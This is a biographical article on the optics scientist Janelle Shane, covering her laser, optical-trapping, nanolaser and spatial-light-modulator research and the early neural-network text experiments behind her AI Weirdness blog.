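# Janelle Shane: from laser research to the AI Weirdness blog

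## Studies and laser research, 2002 to 2014

Janelle Shane is an American optics scientist and writer who works on lasers and on devices that steer and shape light. She is best known for AI Weirdness, a blog of comic experiments with artificial intelligence (AI) that she writes in her spare time, and for the book that grew out of it, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019). Both are about machine learning, in which programs find their own rules from examples or by trial and error instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of her experiments use neural networks, which are programs made of many simple linked units. Training adjusts the strength of the links until the output fits the training examples. Shane took her three degrees in electrical engineering and physics, went into laser research, and kept up an interest in AI that began with a lecture in her first year at university.

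### Goodman's lecture

Shane started at Michigan State University in 2002 and happened to go to a talk by Erik Goodman, a professor who worked on genetic algorithms. She tells this story in *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, a 2020 interview with the online fiction and art magazine Penumbric, and in *Photonics Unfettered*, a profile by SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics.

A genetic algorithm is a search method modelled on evolution. In one of Goodman's examples, the aim is to design a car bumper that crumples well in a crash. The programmer starts with a population of candidate shapes, each stored as a list of numbers. A fitness function scores each candidate on how well it crumples, and the program discards the worst. The survivors become parents of the next generation. The program makes each new shape by mixing the numbers of two parents or by copying one with a small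 random change, called a mutation. It scores the new generation in the same way, and after many rounds the population fills up with shapes that score well. No one specifies what a bumper looks like. In Shane's retelling, the result was a "weird organic mess" that no human would have designed. It crumpled in the right way, but the people who ran the search weren't sure how it worked or how to get the same effect in another design.

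The other example went wrong. Some chemists wanted to find the most stable arrangement of the atoms in a molecule, which is the one with the lowest energy, so their fitness function rewarded low energy. The algorithm produced an arrangement with remarkably low energy, but when the chemists looked at it more closely, they found all the atoms at the same point in space. This is physically impossible, but nobody had included a rule against it, so the search had worked correctly on the problem as the chemists had written it.

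Shane tells both stories from memory, some eighteen years after the lecture, and doesn't name the groups behind them, so they are better treated as a lecturer's anecdotes than as documented experiments. She told Penumbric that what caught her interest was the mix of useful and hilarious results, all of them unexpected.

### Shaped pulses at Michigan State

"I didn't do my research in that area," she added in the same interview. That is true of nearly everything she published, but as an undergraduate she spent some time in a research group that worked on genetic algorithms. She then moved to the laboratory of Marcos Dantus, a Michigan State chemist who used very short laser pulses to control what molecules do.

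Femtosecond pulses last from a few to a few hundred millionths of a billionth of a second. The shorter a pulse is, the wider the band of wavelengths it must contain. A pulse shaper spreads these colours out with a grating, delays some of them relative to others, and recombines them. The pulse keeps the same colours and energy, but the colours arrive in a different order. This makes little difference to ordinary absorption of light, but it matters a great deal when a molecule absorbs two photons at once, because the result then depends on how pairs of colours combine. With a well-chosen pattern of delays, a pulse can excite one transition without exciting its neighbours.

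There are too many possible patterns to test them all. In *Selective nonlinear optical excitation with pulses shaped by pseudorandom Galois fields* (2006), Lozovoy, Xu and colleagues studied the simplest kind, in which each slice of the spectrum gets one of two settings. They used up to 608 slices, which allows 2^608 patterns, or about 10^183. Many groups had searched for useful patterns with learning algorithms, such as genetic algorithms, which try many pulses and keep whatever works. In *Control of Molecular Fragmentation Using Binary Phase-Shaped Femtosecond Laser Pulses*, Lozovoy, Gunaratne and colleagues thought that efforts at laser control had still not produced a solid scientific understanding, and they systematically tested a restricted set of pulses instead.

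Shane's own paper from this period has the same aim. In *Search Space Mapping*, Shane, Lozovoy and Dantus (2006) described a quick way to map how an experiment's outcome varies with its settings. They tried it on para-nitrotoluene, a molecule that shaped laser pulses can ionize and break into fragments. The map shows chemists the main trends in how the pulses control the molecule, whereas a plain search would find only the best pulse without explaining why it worked.

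Her doctoral dissertation lists seven papers she wrote with Dantus, and this is the only one on which she is first author. Vadim Lozovoy, a colleague in the same department, is first author of both the Galois-field paper and the work on molecular fragmentation, though online lists sometimes credit them to Shane alone. She received her bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering, with honors, in 2007.

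### Optical trapping at St Andrews

In August 2007 she moved to the University of St Andrews in Scotland to work with the physicist Kishan Dholakia. The research took about a year. She submitted her thesis in January 2009, after starting doctoral work in California, and received her MPhil in physics that year.

Dholakia's field was optical trapping, a technique that Arthur Ashkin introduced in the 1970s for holding microscopic objects with light. A transparent bead bends the light that passes through it. This changes the light's momentum, so by Newton's third law the light pushes the bead in the opposite direction. In a tightly focused beam, the combined force pulls the bead towards the brightest point and holds it there as if on a spring. The stiffness of this spring is called the trap stiffness.

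Most traps use a continuous beam. A pulsed beam of the same average power concentrates its energy into brief peaks, and at the peaks the light is intense enough to set off two-photon effects in the trapped object, such as making a dye glow. Shorter pulses have higher peaks. Yet nobody had trapped anything with pulses below 50 femtoseconds (fs), although such lasers had been on sale for years, because a microscope ruins them. Some colours travel through glass faster than others, so a pulse with a wide band of colours smears out on its way to the sample. For a bell-shaped pulse of initial duration $\tau_i$, the duration on arrival is

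$$\tau_f = \tau_i\sqrt{1 + \frac{16(\ln 2)^2\,\varphi_2^2}{\tau_i^4}}$$

where $\varphi_2$ measures how strongly the glass separates the colours. Shane, Mazilu and colleagues, in *Optical trapping using ultrashort 12.9fs pulses*, a 2008 conference paper, took 7,000 fs² as typical of a good microscope. With that value a 120 fs pulse arrives at about 200 fs, which is tolerable. A 12 fs pulse arrives at about 1,600 fs, so the pulse that started out ten times shorter ends up eight times longer.

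The method for correcting the microscope's delays came from Michigan, where Shane had co-written a 2007 paper on it in Dantus's group. In this method, called Multiphoton Intrapulse Interference Phase Scan, the experimenter puts a crystal that converts some of the laser light to twice its frequency where the sample will go. A pulse shaper then applies a series of known delays across the spectrum, and the experimenter observes how the converted light changes. A computer uses those changes to calculate the delays that the microscope introduces, and the shaper applies the opposite delays in advance. At St Andrews this brought pulses of 12.9 fs to the focus of the trap and raised the amount of frequency-doubled light by about 740% at the same average power. Because the laser drifted, the researchers had to repeat the measurement every day and sometimes several times a day.

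With the pulse under control, the group could ask whether its length makes any difference to the trap. Theory suggested that it should not. Michael Mazilu, a co-worker, outlined the argument that Shane (2009), in *Optical micromanipulation using dispersion-compensated and phase-shaped ultrashort pulsed lasers*, set out in full. Averaged over time, the force on the bead depends on the light's spectrum $\hat a(\omega)$ only through

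$$\int \hat a(\omega)\,\hat a^{*}(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Stretching a pulse with a shaper changes the phases of $\hat a$ but not the magnitudes. Multiplying $\hat a$ by its complex conjugate cancels the phases, so the average force stays the same.

They trapped silica beads 780 nanometres (nm) across in water, with 47 milliwatts of light at the sample, and stretched the pulses in steps from 12.9 to 500 fs. They used silica because at these powers the pulses blew polymer beads apart and made bubbles around gold ones. A four-quadrant detector measured each bead's jitter 30,000 times a second, and they calculated the trap's stiffness from the spectrum of the jitter. They did this with three beads, recording each for 40 seconds at every pulse length. The stiffness stayed the same to within 9% over the whole range of pulse lengths. Shane thought part of that variation came from small changes in the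 beam as the shaper switched settings.

Shane, Mazilu and colleagues published this null result in *Optics Express* in 2010, in *Effect of pulse temporal shape on optical trapping and impulse transfer*; Shane and Mazilu contributed equally. The paper also showed that the two-photon glow from beads containing a fluorescent dye faded as the pulses got longer. The null result is therefore useful, because an experimenter can use the shaper to strengthen or weaken such effects while the trap holds the bead just as firmly.

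The finding may not hold for all materials and bead sizes. The theory assumes, among other things, that the bead's refractive index doesn't change with the intensity of the light, and Shane listed materials for which this might fail. The group also couldn't hold single beads of 50 or 100 nm with the power they had, so they didn't test the smallest sizes. *Comparing Femtosecond Optical Tweezers with Conventional CW Optical Tweezers* (2024) reports measurements on polystyrene in which a pulsed trap was clearly stiffer than a continuous one for beads of 250 nm radius. These measurements make it too strong to say that pulse shape never matters, but they don't necessarily contradict the St Andrews result, since they used a different material and compared pulsed with continuous light rather than long with short pulses.

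Shane originally proposed a more medical project. Her fellowship application of November 2006 was for photoporation, in which a laser opens a temporary hole in a cell's membrane to let in DNA or a drug. She thought 12-femtosecond pulses would do this at lower power and with less heat damage. By the end of the thesis she had a suitable beam with corrected pulses, but the work on cells was still under way.

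### Nanolasers at San Diego

At the University of California, San Diego, Shane joined Yeshaiahu Fainman's group and turned to nanolasers, which are about as small as the wavelength of the light they emit. The aim was to use light to send data inside a computer. Electrical wires heat up and interfere with one another as they carry more data, while a single glass fibre can carry many colours of light at once, each with its own data. To get the same benefit on a chip, engineers need lasers small enough to fit on it.

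Shane explained the work to the general public in *Lasers could make the Internet faster and cleaner* (Murdock, 2016), a University of California feature. The lasers had to be about a hundred times thinner than a human hair. By her estimate, that is also a hundred times smaller than a typical dust particle, and every breath of air contains about a million of those particles. One speck in the wrong place spoils the device, and Shane compared building one to doing chemistry with "blimps floating around in the room".

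Shane (2014), in *Design of Robust, Low-Threshold Wavelength-Scale Nanolasers using Optical and Thermal Analysis*, gave the technical version. (The dissertation's epigraph is her "first published academic work", composed at the age of six: "Horses like to run. And talk to the others.") A laser needs a material that amplifies light, here a semiconductor fed with electric current, and a cavity that keeps sending the light back through it. On every pass some light leaks out or gets absorbed. Threshold is the point at which amplification makes up for those losses, and below it the device is only a dim lamp. The amplification that the semiconductor must supply is

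$$g_{th} = \frac{2\pi n}{\lambda\,\Gamma\,Q}$$

where $n$ is the refractive index, $\lambda$ the wavelength, $\Gamma$ the share of the light that overlaps the amplifying material, and $Q$ a measure of how well the cavity holds on to light. A good cavity has a low threshold. One way to hold light in a tiny cylinder is a whispering-gallery mode, in which it runs around the rim and meets itself again, much as a whisper travels around the dome of St Paul's Cathedral in London.

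Shrinking the laser makes all of this harder. A smaller laser has less semiconductor to amplify light, and a larger share of it lies near a surface, where defects use up current without producing light. The wasted current produces heat, and so does the electrical resistance of the narrow pillar. Heat weakens the amplification and makes the metal around the cavity absorb more light, so the laser needs more current, which produces more heat. Many early nanolasers therefore worked only at very low temperatures.

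Heat was therefore the likely explanation when one of the group's lasers performed badly. The laser was a pillar with an amplifying disc of about 575 nm radius between two semiconductor pedestals, inside a shield of aluminium oxide about 170 nm thick and an outer coat of silver. The aluminium oxide was meant to carry heat away, since it can conduct heat far better than the usual silicon dioxide. Even at 77 kelvin (K), or −196 °C, the device's light narrowed to a fairly pure colour and then stopped improving, and the device may never have reached the lasing threshold. Qing Gu led the study, and Shane, the second author, was responsible for the optical and thermal simulations.

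Shane modelled the pillar's actual shape, taken from electron microscope photographs, instead of the cylinder in the design. The walls sloped, and the pedestals were hardly narrower than the disc, so light leaked out through the bottom. The simulated threshold was about 10,600 per centimetre, meaning that light would have to nearly triple in strength over every thousandth of a millimetre. An idealized pillar with straight walls and evenly narrowed pedestals needed 103 per centimetre. Heating played little part, since the laser did no better when the group drove it with short bursts of current to keep it cool.

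The remedy was to undercut the pedestals, etching them further in above and below the disc. The improved laser existed only as a simulation, in which Shane kept the disc and shield unchanged, including the disc's sloping walls. She found that the best undercut for the lower pedestal was 174 nm, compared with about 20 nm in the fabricated laser. At room temperature, this cut the threshold by 99.7%, from 10,610 per centimetre to roughly 30. Narrower pedestals carry away less heat, which raised concerns about overheating. But with a current of 0.5 milliamperes and surroundings at 300 K, the simulated laser reached 327 K, or about 54 °C, almost the same temperature as the old design. That figure assumes a middling value for the heat conductivity of aluminium oxide, for which published measurements differ more than tenfold, and the group hadn't measured its own film.

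The more general result may be more useful, because etching never produces exactly the walls the designer specified. Shane calculated that in lasers without any undercut, a wall tilt of half a degree would raise the threshold of the smallest design, with a disc of 225 nm radius, past 1,000 per centimetre, making operation at room temperature unlikely. Narrowing the lower pedestal by a quarter brought the threshold down to 100 or less for all three sizes she tried, even when the disc walls leaned by 20 degrees. She received a PhD in electrical engineering, specialising in photonics, for the dissertation in 2014.

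## Optics work in industry, from Boulder Nonlinear Systems to Meadowlark Optics

After her doctorate, Shane joined Boulder Nonlinear Systems (BNS), a small company in Lafayette, Colorado, that builds custom devices for controlling light. Inknowvation, a database of US small-business research awards, lists two core technologies for BNS. One is the liquid-crystal spatial light modulator (SLM), a programmable array of pixels that reshapes a light beam, for example into a hologram. The other is the liquid crystal polarization grating (LCPG), a thin optical element that steers light in different directions depending on its polarization. NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Defense and defence contractors have funded research there.

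In 2014, the year Shane finished her PhD, BNS sold its commercial products group to Meadowlark Optics, another Colorado firm. According to BizWest's *Meadowlark Optics acquires portion of Boulder Nonlinear* (2014), seven employees and their equipment moved to Meadowlark's plant in Frederick. The trade notice *Meadowlark Acquires Boulder Nonlinear Systems* said that BNS would now work mostly on research and development. This suited Shane, who told SPIE that she had known she wanted to go into industry and that the job "merges post-doc-style research with business". She told PC Magazine (2019) that steering light has so many applications that she got to work in many different areas, and she told Penumbric that she could more or less choose her projects.

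It's less clear when she started. She told SPIE that BNS had been developing a fast SLM since 2015, "since before I joined the company". By 16 September 2016 she was first author of a conference paper with BNS colleagues, so she must have joined in 2015 or 2016. Grantome, a database of US research grants, lists an NIH-funded BNS project to build a large, fast SLM for neuroscience, starting on 27 September 2015. If that is the project she meant, she joined within the following twelve months.

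### Steering light without moving parts

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser light. To look in a new direction, it usually has to turn a mirror or the whole instrument. On a spacecraft, moving parts add weight, and a spinning part also disturbs the craft's motion. Liquid crystal polarization gratings (LCPGs) steer the light without moving parts. According to a conference abstract in SPIE's digital library, Boulder Nonlinear Systems (BNS) and North Carolina State University had developed a way of steering with stacks of LCPGs, and BNS held an exclusive licence to the technology.

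The gratings work with circularly polarized light, in which the electric field turns like a corkscrew, either left-handed or right-handed. Across the surface of an LCPG the molecules gradually change direction, in a pattern that repeats after a distance $\Lambda$. Light of wavelength $\lambda$ that arrives head-on leaves at an angle

$$\theta = \pm\arcsin\frac{\lambda}{\Lambda}$$

with the plus sign for one handedness and the minus sign for the other. In front of the grating sits a liquid crystal switch, which either reverses the handedness or leaves it alone, depending on the voltage. Changing the voltage therefore sends the beam to the other side, and nothing moves except the molecules in the switch. Shane put the efficiency at 99.5%.

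She used this in a NASA-funded project for the Astrobee robots, which fly freely inside the International Space Station. The robots were to navigate with a flash lidar, a camera that lights up a whole scene at once and times the returning light at every pixel. The camera captures only what is in front of it, so the gratings pointed its view in eight directions in turn, at video rate. The team stitched the eight views into a picture of a model space station.

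Each extra grating and switch doubles the number of directions, so a stack of $N$ gives $2^N$, according to Meadowlark Optics' *Liquid Crystal Polarization Grating Technology*, a product datasheet. Three stages would be enough for the Astrobee camera:

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8, \qquad 0.995^3 \approx 0.985$$

About 98.5% of the light would then get through, or 97% if it crossed the same stack both ways. This is only an illustration, because neither the datasheet nor SPIE gives the number of gratings in the device. The estimate also leaves out losses in the switches and at the glass surfaces, which can be larger than those in the gratings. For a different LCPG system, built for a Doppler lidar, Meadowlark Optics gives a total loss of one decibel, or about a fifth of the light.

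A related project studied whether LCPGs would suit a planetary lander, which has to detect obstacles on the way down and steer towards safe ground. Shane also worked on a version for microscopes that changes the focus of the light instead of its direction. To look at a deeper layer of a sample, biologists normally move the sample or the objective lens up or down, and both can be heavy. With LCPG lenses, the microscope can switch between layers very quickly without moving either one.

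### Holograms on the space station

An SLM is more flexible than a stack of gratings because it can send light to many places at once. In the type BNS builds, a layer of liquid crystal lies between a silicon chip with a grid of tiny electrodes and a glass cover with one transparent electrode. The voltage at each pixel turns the molecules there, which changes how much the light is delayed before it reflects back out. If the delay increases steadily across the array, the beam leaves at an angle, as if from a tilted mirror. A curved pattern of delays focuses the beam like a lens. A computer can combine many such patterns into one hologram, which splits a single laser beam into separate beams and aims and focuses each independently.

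At St Andrews, Shane had trapped microscopic beads with light, which is one use for such beams. *A holographic optical tweezers module for the International Space Station* (Shane, Serati and colleagues, 2016) describes equipment designed to hold many particles at once in orbit. The aim was to study particles suspended in a liquid. Makers of paints, medicines and shampoos want such particles to stay suspended for as long as possible, but on Earth, settling and turbulence hide the slower effects. In the first experiments of this kind on the station, researchers only watched the particles. With the tweezers, they could place the particles in a chosen three-dimensional arrangement and repeat the experiment from the same starting point.

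The module had to tolerate both vibration and weightlessness, and weightlessness causes problems that are easy to overlook. Shane gave Penumbric the example of cooling. Warm air doesn't rise in orbit, so it stays around a hot component unless a fan blows it away.

The tweezers module appears to have been a design that never flew. In SPIE's later profile, Shane describes a pilot project for NASA to add a device for studying particle suspensions to a microscope on the station, and the profile reports that it was "never implemented". This is almost certainly the same project. Some online biographies still describe the module as being in development at BNS, but they are out of date.

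### A faster SLM for neuroscience

The SLM project that had begun before Shane arrived was for optogenetics, in which neuroscientists give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that the neurons fire when light hits them. Neurons of different circuits are tangled together, so lighting a whole region would set off all of them. A hologram can instead put a small spot of light on each neuron the experimenter has chosen. *Designing a new spatial light modulator for holographic photostimulation* (Shane, McKnight and colleagues, 2019) describes the device that BNS built for this, the MacroSLM. It has 1,536 × 1,536 pixels, nine times as many as the 512 × 512 model featured in NASA's *Processing at the Speed of Light* (2003).

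More pixels let the device reach more neurons efficiently. To send a beam sideways, the SLM displays a ramp of delay that climbs by one wavelength, drops back and climbs again. Pixels can only build the ramp in steps. If each ramp is $Z$ pixels long, the share of the light that reaches the intended spot is at most

$$\eta = \left[\frac{\sin(\pi/Z)}{\pi/Z}\right]^2$$

which is 41% for two pixels, 81% for four and 95% for eight. The further a neuron lies from the centre of the view, the more ramps have to fit across the array, and the fewer pixels each ramp gets. Doubling the number of pixels across the array, with the same microscope view, would therefore raise a spot at the very edge from 41% to 81%. The gain in excitation is larger still, because these experiments rely on two-photon absorption, which depends on the square of the brightness. Focusing on layers at different depths uses up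 pixels in a similar way.

The second requirement was speed. Most SLMs on the market are repurposed display chips that show about 60 images a second, whereas neural circuits change within milliseconds. Speed matters most when the experimenter wants to change the hologram in response to what the animal or its neurons have just done. At 60 images a second, up to 17 milliseconds may pass before the SLM acts on a command. The MacroSLM can interrupt an image that is still loading, and responds in about 6 millionths of a second.

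After that the liquid crystal itself has to turn, and this is the slow part. When the voltage changes at time $t_0$, the delay at a pixel, written as a phase $\phi$, moves from its old value $\phi_0$ towards its new value $\phi_1$ roughly as

$$\phi(t) = \phi_0 + (\phi_1 - \phi_0)\left(1 - e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ depends on the liquid and on the direction of the change. The movement starts fast and slows down as it gets close. BNS therefore used overdrive: the electronics first apply a voltage that belongs to a more distant value, then switch to the correct voltage when the pixel arrives. By this formula a pixel needs $2.3\tau$ to get 90% of the way without overdrive. If the electronics aim twice as far, it gets all the way in $0.69\tau$.

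Every pixel needs its own overdrive voltage, and the electronics reload the whole array 1,250 times a second, or almost three billion voltages a second. Shane compared this to streaming a high-definition film every second. A main processor divides the work among eight others, each of which handles one section of the array. The team also kept the liquid crystal at 45 °C, warm enough to flow easily.

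To measure the speed, they switched between holograms that did and didn't put a spot of light on a detector. At 500 holograms a second, the signal was still 96% as strong as in a slow test. They used infrared light of 1,064 nanometres, close to the wavelength the experiments would use. This makes the figure more convincing, because liquid crystals often respond more than three times faster to visible light. The NIH grant proposal described a device with 1,280 × 1,280 pixels and a switching time of one millisecond, so if the MacroSLM came out of that project, it had more pixels than planned but about half the speed.

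### The Stanford experiment

The first major results came from Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford University, which studies neural circuits. Neuroscientists can show a mouse something and record which neurons respond, but the recording doesn't prove that those neurons produce the perception. The Stanford group wanted to make the same neurons fire without showing the mouse anything and test whether it behaved as if it had seen something. Shane called it "some kind of mouse version of The Matrix".

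Marshel, Kim and colleagues, including Shane and her BNS colleague Douglas McKnight, reported the experiment in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, published in *Science* in August 2019. They showed mice moving vertical or horizontal stripes and noted which neurons in the visual cortex responded more strongly to each. Then they replayed the activity with holograms. A single MacroSLM took about two milliseconds for each new pattern, so they placed several in the same light path and used them in turn to reach a thousand patterns a second.

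In four mice with no training in the task, the researchers stimulated groups of about 30 neurons that shared a preference. Other neurons with the same preference tended to join in, although no light had been aimed at them. For comparison, the researchers stimulated equally large groups of randomly chosen neurons. Mice that had learned to tell vertical from horizontal stripes made the correct choice when they received only the matching stimulation. In Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019), Deisseroth wondered why random activity doesn't make us hallucinate all the time if as few as 20 or so neurons can create a perception.

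Shane also called the experiment's intended effect a hallucination. The evidence that the mice hallucinated is good but indirect. They acted as if they had seen stripes, and the activity that spread through their visual cortex resembled the activity that real stripes produce, but mice can't report what they experienced.

### Mantis shrimp and two grants

When PC Magazine asked Shane for her strangest project, she chose a virtual reality arena for mantis shrimp. These animals see polarization and a great many colours, and ordinary screens don't come close to testing their eyes, so biologists have trouble finding out exactly what they can see. Part of the project was to find ways of showing them images made of polarization.

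By 2021 Shane was also leading funded projects. Inknowvation's *Programmable Phase Nulling Interferometer* lists her as principal investigator on a two-phase NASA award of $872,849. An interferometer checks the shape of a telescope mirror by combining light from the mirror with light from a reference. If the two shapes differ too much for the instrument to measure, manufacturers order a custom hologram as the reference, which typically costs $10,000 and takes six months. BNS proposed adding an SLM to the instrument, programmed to cancel most of the difference, so that one hologram could be used for a range of mirrors. The first phase was worth $123,014 and the second, from July 2021 to July 2023, was worth $749,835. The listing's dates of 2018 and 2019 for the first phase are probably a mistake, since it also gives 2020 as the award year and the contract number fits 2020.

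The other award, from the NIH, was for an SLM that would be much faster than the MacroSLM. Rikky Muller's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, had made arrays of microscopic mirrors that move up and down like pistons. Moving a mirror changes the distance the light travels, which delays it just as liquid crystal does. The mirrors can move about 10,000 times a second. The plan was to drive them with BNS electronics. A first prototype would have 64 × 64 mirrors and produce up to 2,500 holograms a second, five times as many as the best liquid crystal devices. A later version would have up to 512 × 512 mirrors and produce up to 10,000 holograms a second.

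Records of this award differ on its principal investigator and end date. NIH RePORTER lists Shane as principal investigator of *A MEMS-Based High-Throughput Photostimulation Device with Commercial Backplane Integration*, a $256,969 award that ran from January 2021 to December 2023. Inknowvation lists the same amount, but with Christopher Hoy as investigator and an end date a year earlier. The NIH's own data should take precedence. A change of investigator and a one-year extension would explain the differences, though neither record mentions them. Inknowvation lists no second phase.

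### Meadowlark Optics

On 1 May 2023, Meadowlark announced that it had acquired the rest of BNS, nine years after buying its commercial SLM business. The announcement, *Meadowlark Optics Acquires Boulder Nonlinear Systems* (Laser Focus World, 2023), describes the BNS research and development team as perhaps the most exciting part of the deal. Shane most likely moved to Meadowlark with that team, though the announcement doesn't name her.

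Shane was working at Meadowlark by 14 May 2025, when she presented *Spatial Light Modulators in Microscopy*, a webinar on how SLMs can replace lenses, gratings and other parts of a microscope. Her webinar biography calls her a senior scientist at Meadowlark who specializes in high-speed and high-power SLMs. Photonics Media, which hosted the webinar, still listed her under Meadowlark in 2026 on its contributor page, *Janelle Shane*, but gave no job title. Senior scientist is therefore her most recent documented position.

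## From laboratory photographs to neural network experiments, 2013 to 2018

The blog that became AI Weirdness was at first a place for laboratory pictures. According to UC San Diego (2017), Shane started it on Tumblr in graduate school, under the name Lewisandquark. By May 2013 she was posting from the cleanroom where she worked on nanolasers.

Many of the pictures came from an electron microscope, and many showed accidents. On 20 July 2013 Shane posted a picture of a speck of dust, magnified about 19,000 times, on a tiny pedestal of semiconductor. The speck had landed on her laser material and shielded the patch beneath it while etching removed the rest. "No, I didn't give it permission," she wrote. An earlier post that month introduced the etching machine, which used plasma to remove metal and glass and could also run Solitaire. The June 2013 posts, still in the AI Weirdness archive, include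 "Mount Gloop", a hill of unidentified residue on a flat piece of semiconductor. Under a photograph of rainbow rings left by dried alcohol, she complained that "whenever I get interesting images, it's usually a sign that something's gone wrong".

By 2015 Shane's subjects included the laboratory's 3D printer, the free snacks that came with optics equipment, and patterns of light from her laser simulations. On 13 November she posted a close-up of a human hair that looked like a cliff on Mars, and the next post in the archive is about recipes.

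### The Silicon Gourmet

Shane's first neural network post on AI Weirdness, *The Silicon Gourmet*, has the date 29 February 2016 in its web address, which fits press coverage a year later that described her recipe posts as about a year old. Tom Brewe had published a list of recipes generated by a neural network, with ingredients such as shredded bourbon and, according to Scientific American, chopped water. Shane wanted to read more of them but couldn't find any, and she told Gizmodo that the only way to get more was to make them.

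She wrote in the post that she was "not a neural network researcher", but she could use char-rnn, free code for training a network to write text one character at a time. Karpathy (2015) had released it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that Karpathy's post went viral. Shane ran the code on a 2010 MacBook Pro, training a network on recipes from a collection by David Shields. She mentioned in later posts that there were about 30,000 recipes. They filled 30 megabytes, or roughly 1,000 characters per recipe.

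The network starts with no knowledge of English or of cooking. It reads the file one character at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next character a probability. The program then compares these probabilities with the character that actually comes next and adjusts the strengths of the links so that the right character would have scored a little higher. Then it repeats this, many times over. The quantity that training tries to reduce is the average loss

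$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the character that really followed.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained similar networks on *War and Peace*. The book uses 87 different text characters, so a blind guess at the next one would be right about 1.1% of the time. Their best network reached a loss of 1.077 on passages it hadn't trained on, which means it typically gave the correct character a probability of about 34%. To write new text, the program picks a character according to the network's probabilities, feeds it back in as input, and picks another.

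Char-rnn saves copies of the network during training, and Shane published samples from several stages. After a few dozen rounds the output was scattered letters, such as "ooi eb d1ec". This was an improvement on the random symbols at the start, because most of the letters were lower case and there were plenty of line breaks. Later the network produced ingredient lists that went on for pages. The lines began with an amount and a unit, but one listed a quarter of a cup of "oz mice". A more advanced version wrote complete recipes with a title, ingredients, directions and a yield, but it put the recipe's source in the middle of the directions and listed "1 cubed chopped whipped cream".

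The neural network generated the recipe "Pears Or To Garnestmeam" after relatively long training. Most of its words are real, and the steps come in a believable order. The cook browns salmon, covers the dish with plastic wrap, chills it, and serves it. But the salmon isn't on the ingredient list, two eggs become four, and pears don't appear in the directions.

Two days later, Shane explained such mistakes in the AI Weirdness post *The neural network doesn't understand ingredients*. The network had learned which kinds of words tend to follow others, but not what they mean or whether a substance is a liquid or a powder. It therefore produced ingredients such as "½ cup unbleached diced cold water" and "1 rosemary, peeled".

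### A memory of 65 characters

Shane blamed the missing pears on memory. The network, she wrote, had "the memory of a goldfish", because it could analyse only 65 characters at a time and had lost the title by the time it reached the instructions. Her example fits this figure neatly. The title has 23 characters, the category "meats" has 5, and the first ingredient line, "¼ lb bones or fresh bread; optional", has 35. With the two line breaks between them, that makes

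$$23 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 35 = 65$$

If the network could use only the last 65 characters, it would start to lose access to the title at the end of the first ingredient line, with four ingredients left before the directions.

The code works slightly differently. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of Karpathy's documentation from late 2015, in which the setting is called the sequence length. When the network gets a character wrong, the program corrects the links by tracing the error back through the preceding steps, and the sequence length limits how many steps it traces. With a length of 65, no error can directly teach the network to use something 200 characters earlier. According to the documentation, the network "might not *find*" connections longer than the sequence length, which is a weaker claim than saying that it can't use them.

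Information can travel further because the network has an internal state that it updates with every character. Programmers usually cut a long text into slices for training, and carry this state over from one slice to the next, as Magenta (2017), a Google project on machine learning in art and music, explains. Char-rnn normally uses a design called long short-term memory, in which each memory cell $c$ changes by the rule

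$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $f_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the cell keeps, and $i_t\,g_t$ is what the latest character adds. A cell that keeps 99.9% at every step still has 79% of the original value after 230 characters, while one that keeps 90% has almost none.

Karpathy and colleagues found cells with long memories in real networks. They limited the training signal to 100 characters, yet one cell tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks for about 230. They suggested that such cells develop on short quotations and then work on longer ones too. So Shane's goldfish comparison fairly describes what her network could easily learn, but 65 characters wasn't a hard limit on its memory. An open quotation mark is also much easier to track than a dish, because there are only two possibilities and the training text contains many short examples. The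 link between a recipe's title and its directions nearly always spans more than 65 characters.

### Readers arrive

For a year the experiments attracted little notice. Shane later told Maxwell Neely-Cohen, in an interview for *The Believer*, that at first she wrote them up mainly for herself. In March 2017, the recipes spread. MetaFilter's *Completely Meat Chocolate Pie* (2017), a discussion that began on 28 March, drew dozens of comments, many from people who said they were laughing too hard to explain what was funny. One reader thought nothing was as funny as robots "trying very hard and not quite succeeding". On other sites people picked the dish they most identified with, and The Mary Sue's *This Neural Network Hilariously Does Not Understand What Humans Like to Eat* (2017) chose "Crimm Grunk Garlic Cleas". Boing Boing (2017) shared the original post on 5 April.

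Shane had already tried superhero names and Pokémon, and within days she had another success with pickup lines. She collected examples from the internet and soon regretted it, because so many were obscene, insulting or aggressive. The network's versions were much nicer. Engadget's *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017) used one of them, "You look like a thing and I love you", as its subheading on 10 April. Shane later used the line as the title of her book.

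In May she gave char-rnn about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams paint colours, each with its name and its red, green and blue values. In her AI Weirdness post *New paint colors invented by neural network*, she asked whether the network could invent new colours with attractive names. The network's names included "Stanky Bean" and "Sindis Poop". New York magazine profiled her the same month. By September an animal shelter had asked her to help name a large group of guinea pigs, and she trained a network on existing guinea pig names.

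Some data sets were funnier than others. Language Log's *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* compares Shane's metal bands, such as "Deathcrack" and "Inhuman Sand", with her early recipes. The band names are more plausible and therefore less funny, whereas the recipes set up sensible expectations and then break them. A recipe also has to stay coherent for a thousand characters, compared with about ten for a band name.

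In April 2018 Shane published SkyKnit, a project in which a community of knitters tried to make patterns she had generated with a neural network. She told Neely-Cohen that her favourite projects are those in which other people do something creative with the output, and that her own part in this one was small. A conference biography published by O'Reilly reports that she has made only one of the recipes generated by a neural network, horseradish brownies, and that they were terrible.

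In an August 2018 post on AI Weirdness, she returned to recipes, this time using textgenrnn, another open-source program for generating text. She trained it for about 15 hours on a graphics processor rented from Google. The results included "Sheet Pepper", whose directions begin, "Combine sugar and sugar and sprinkle with the sugar." She noticed that textgenrnn seemed to make different mistakes from char-rnn. More computing power hadn't made the recipes coherent, though she had left the memory setting at its default of 40 characters, shorter than the 65 she had used on the old laptop.

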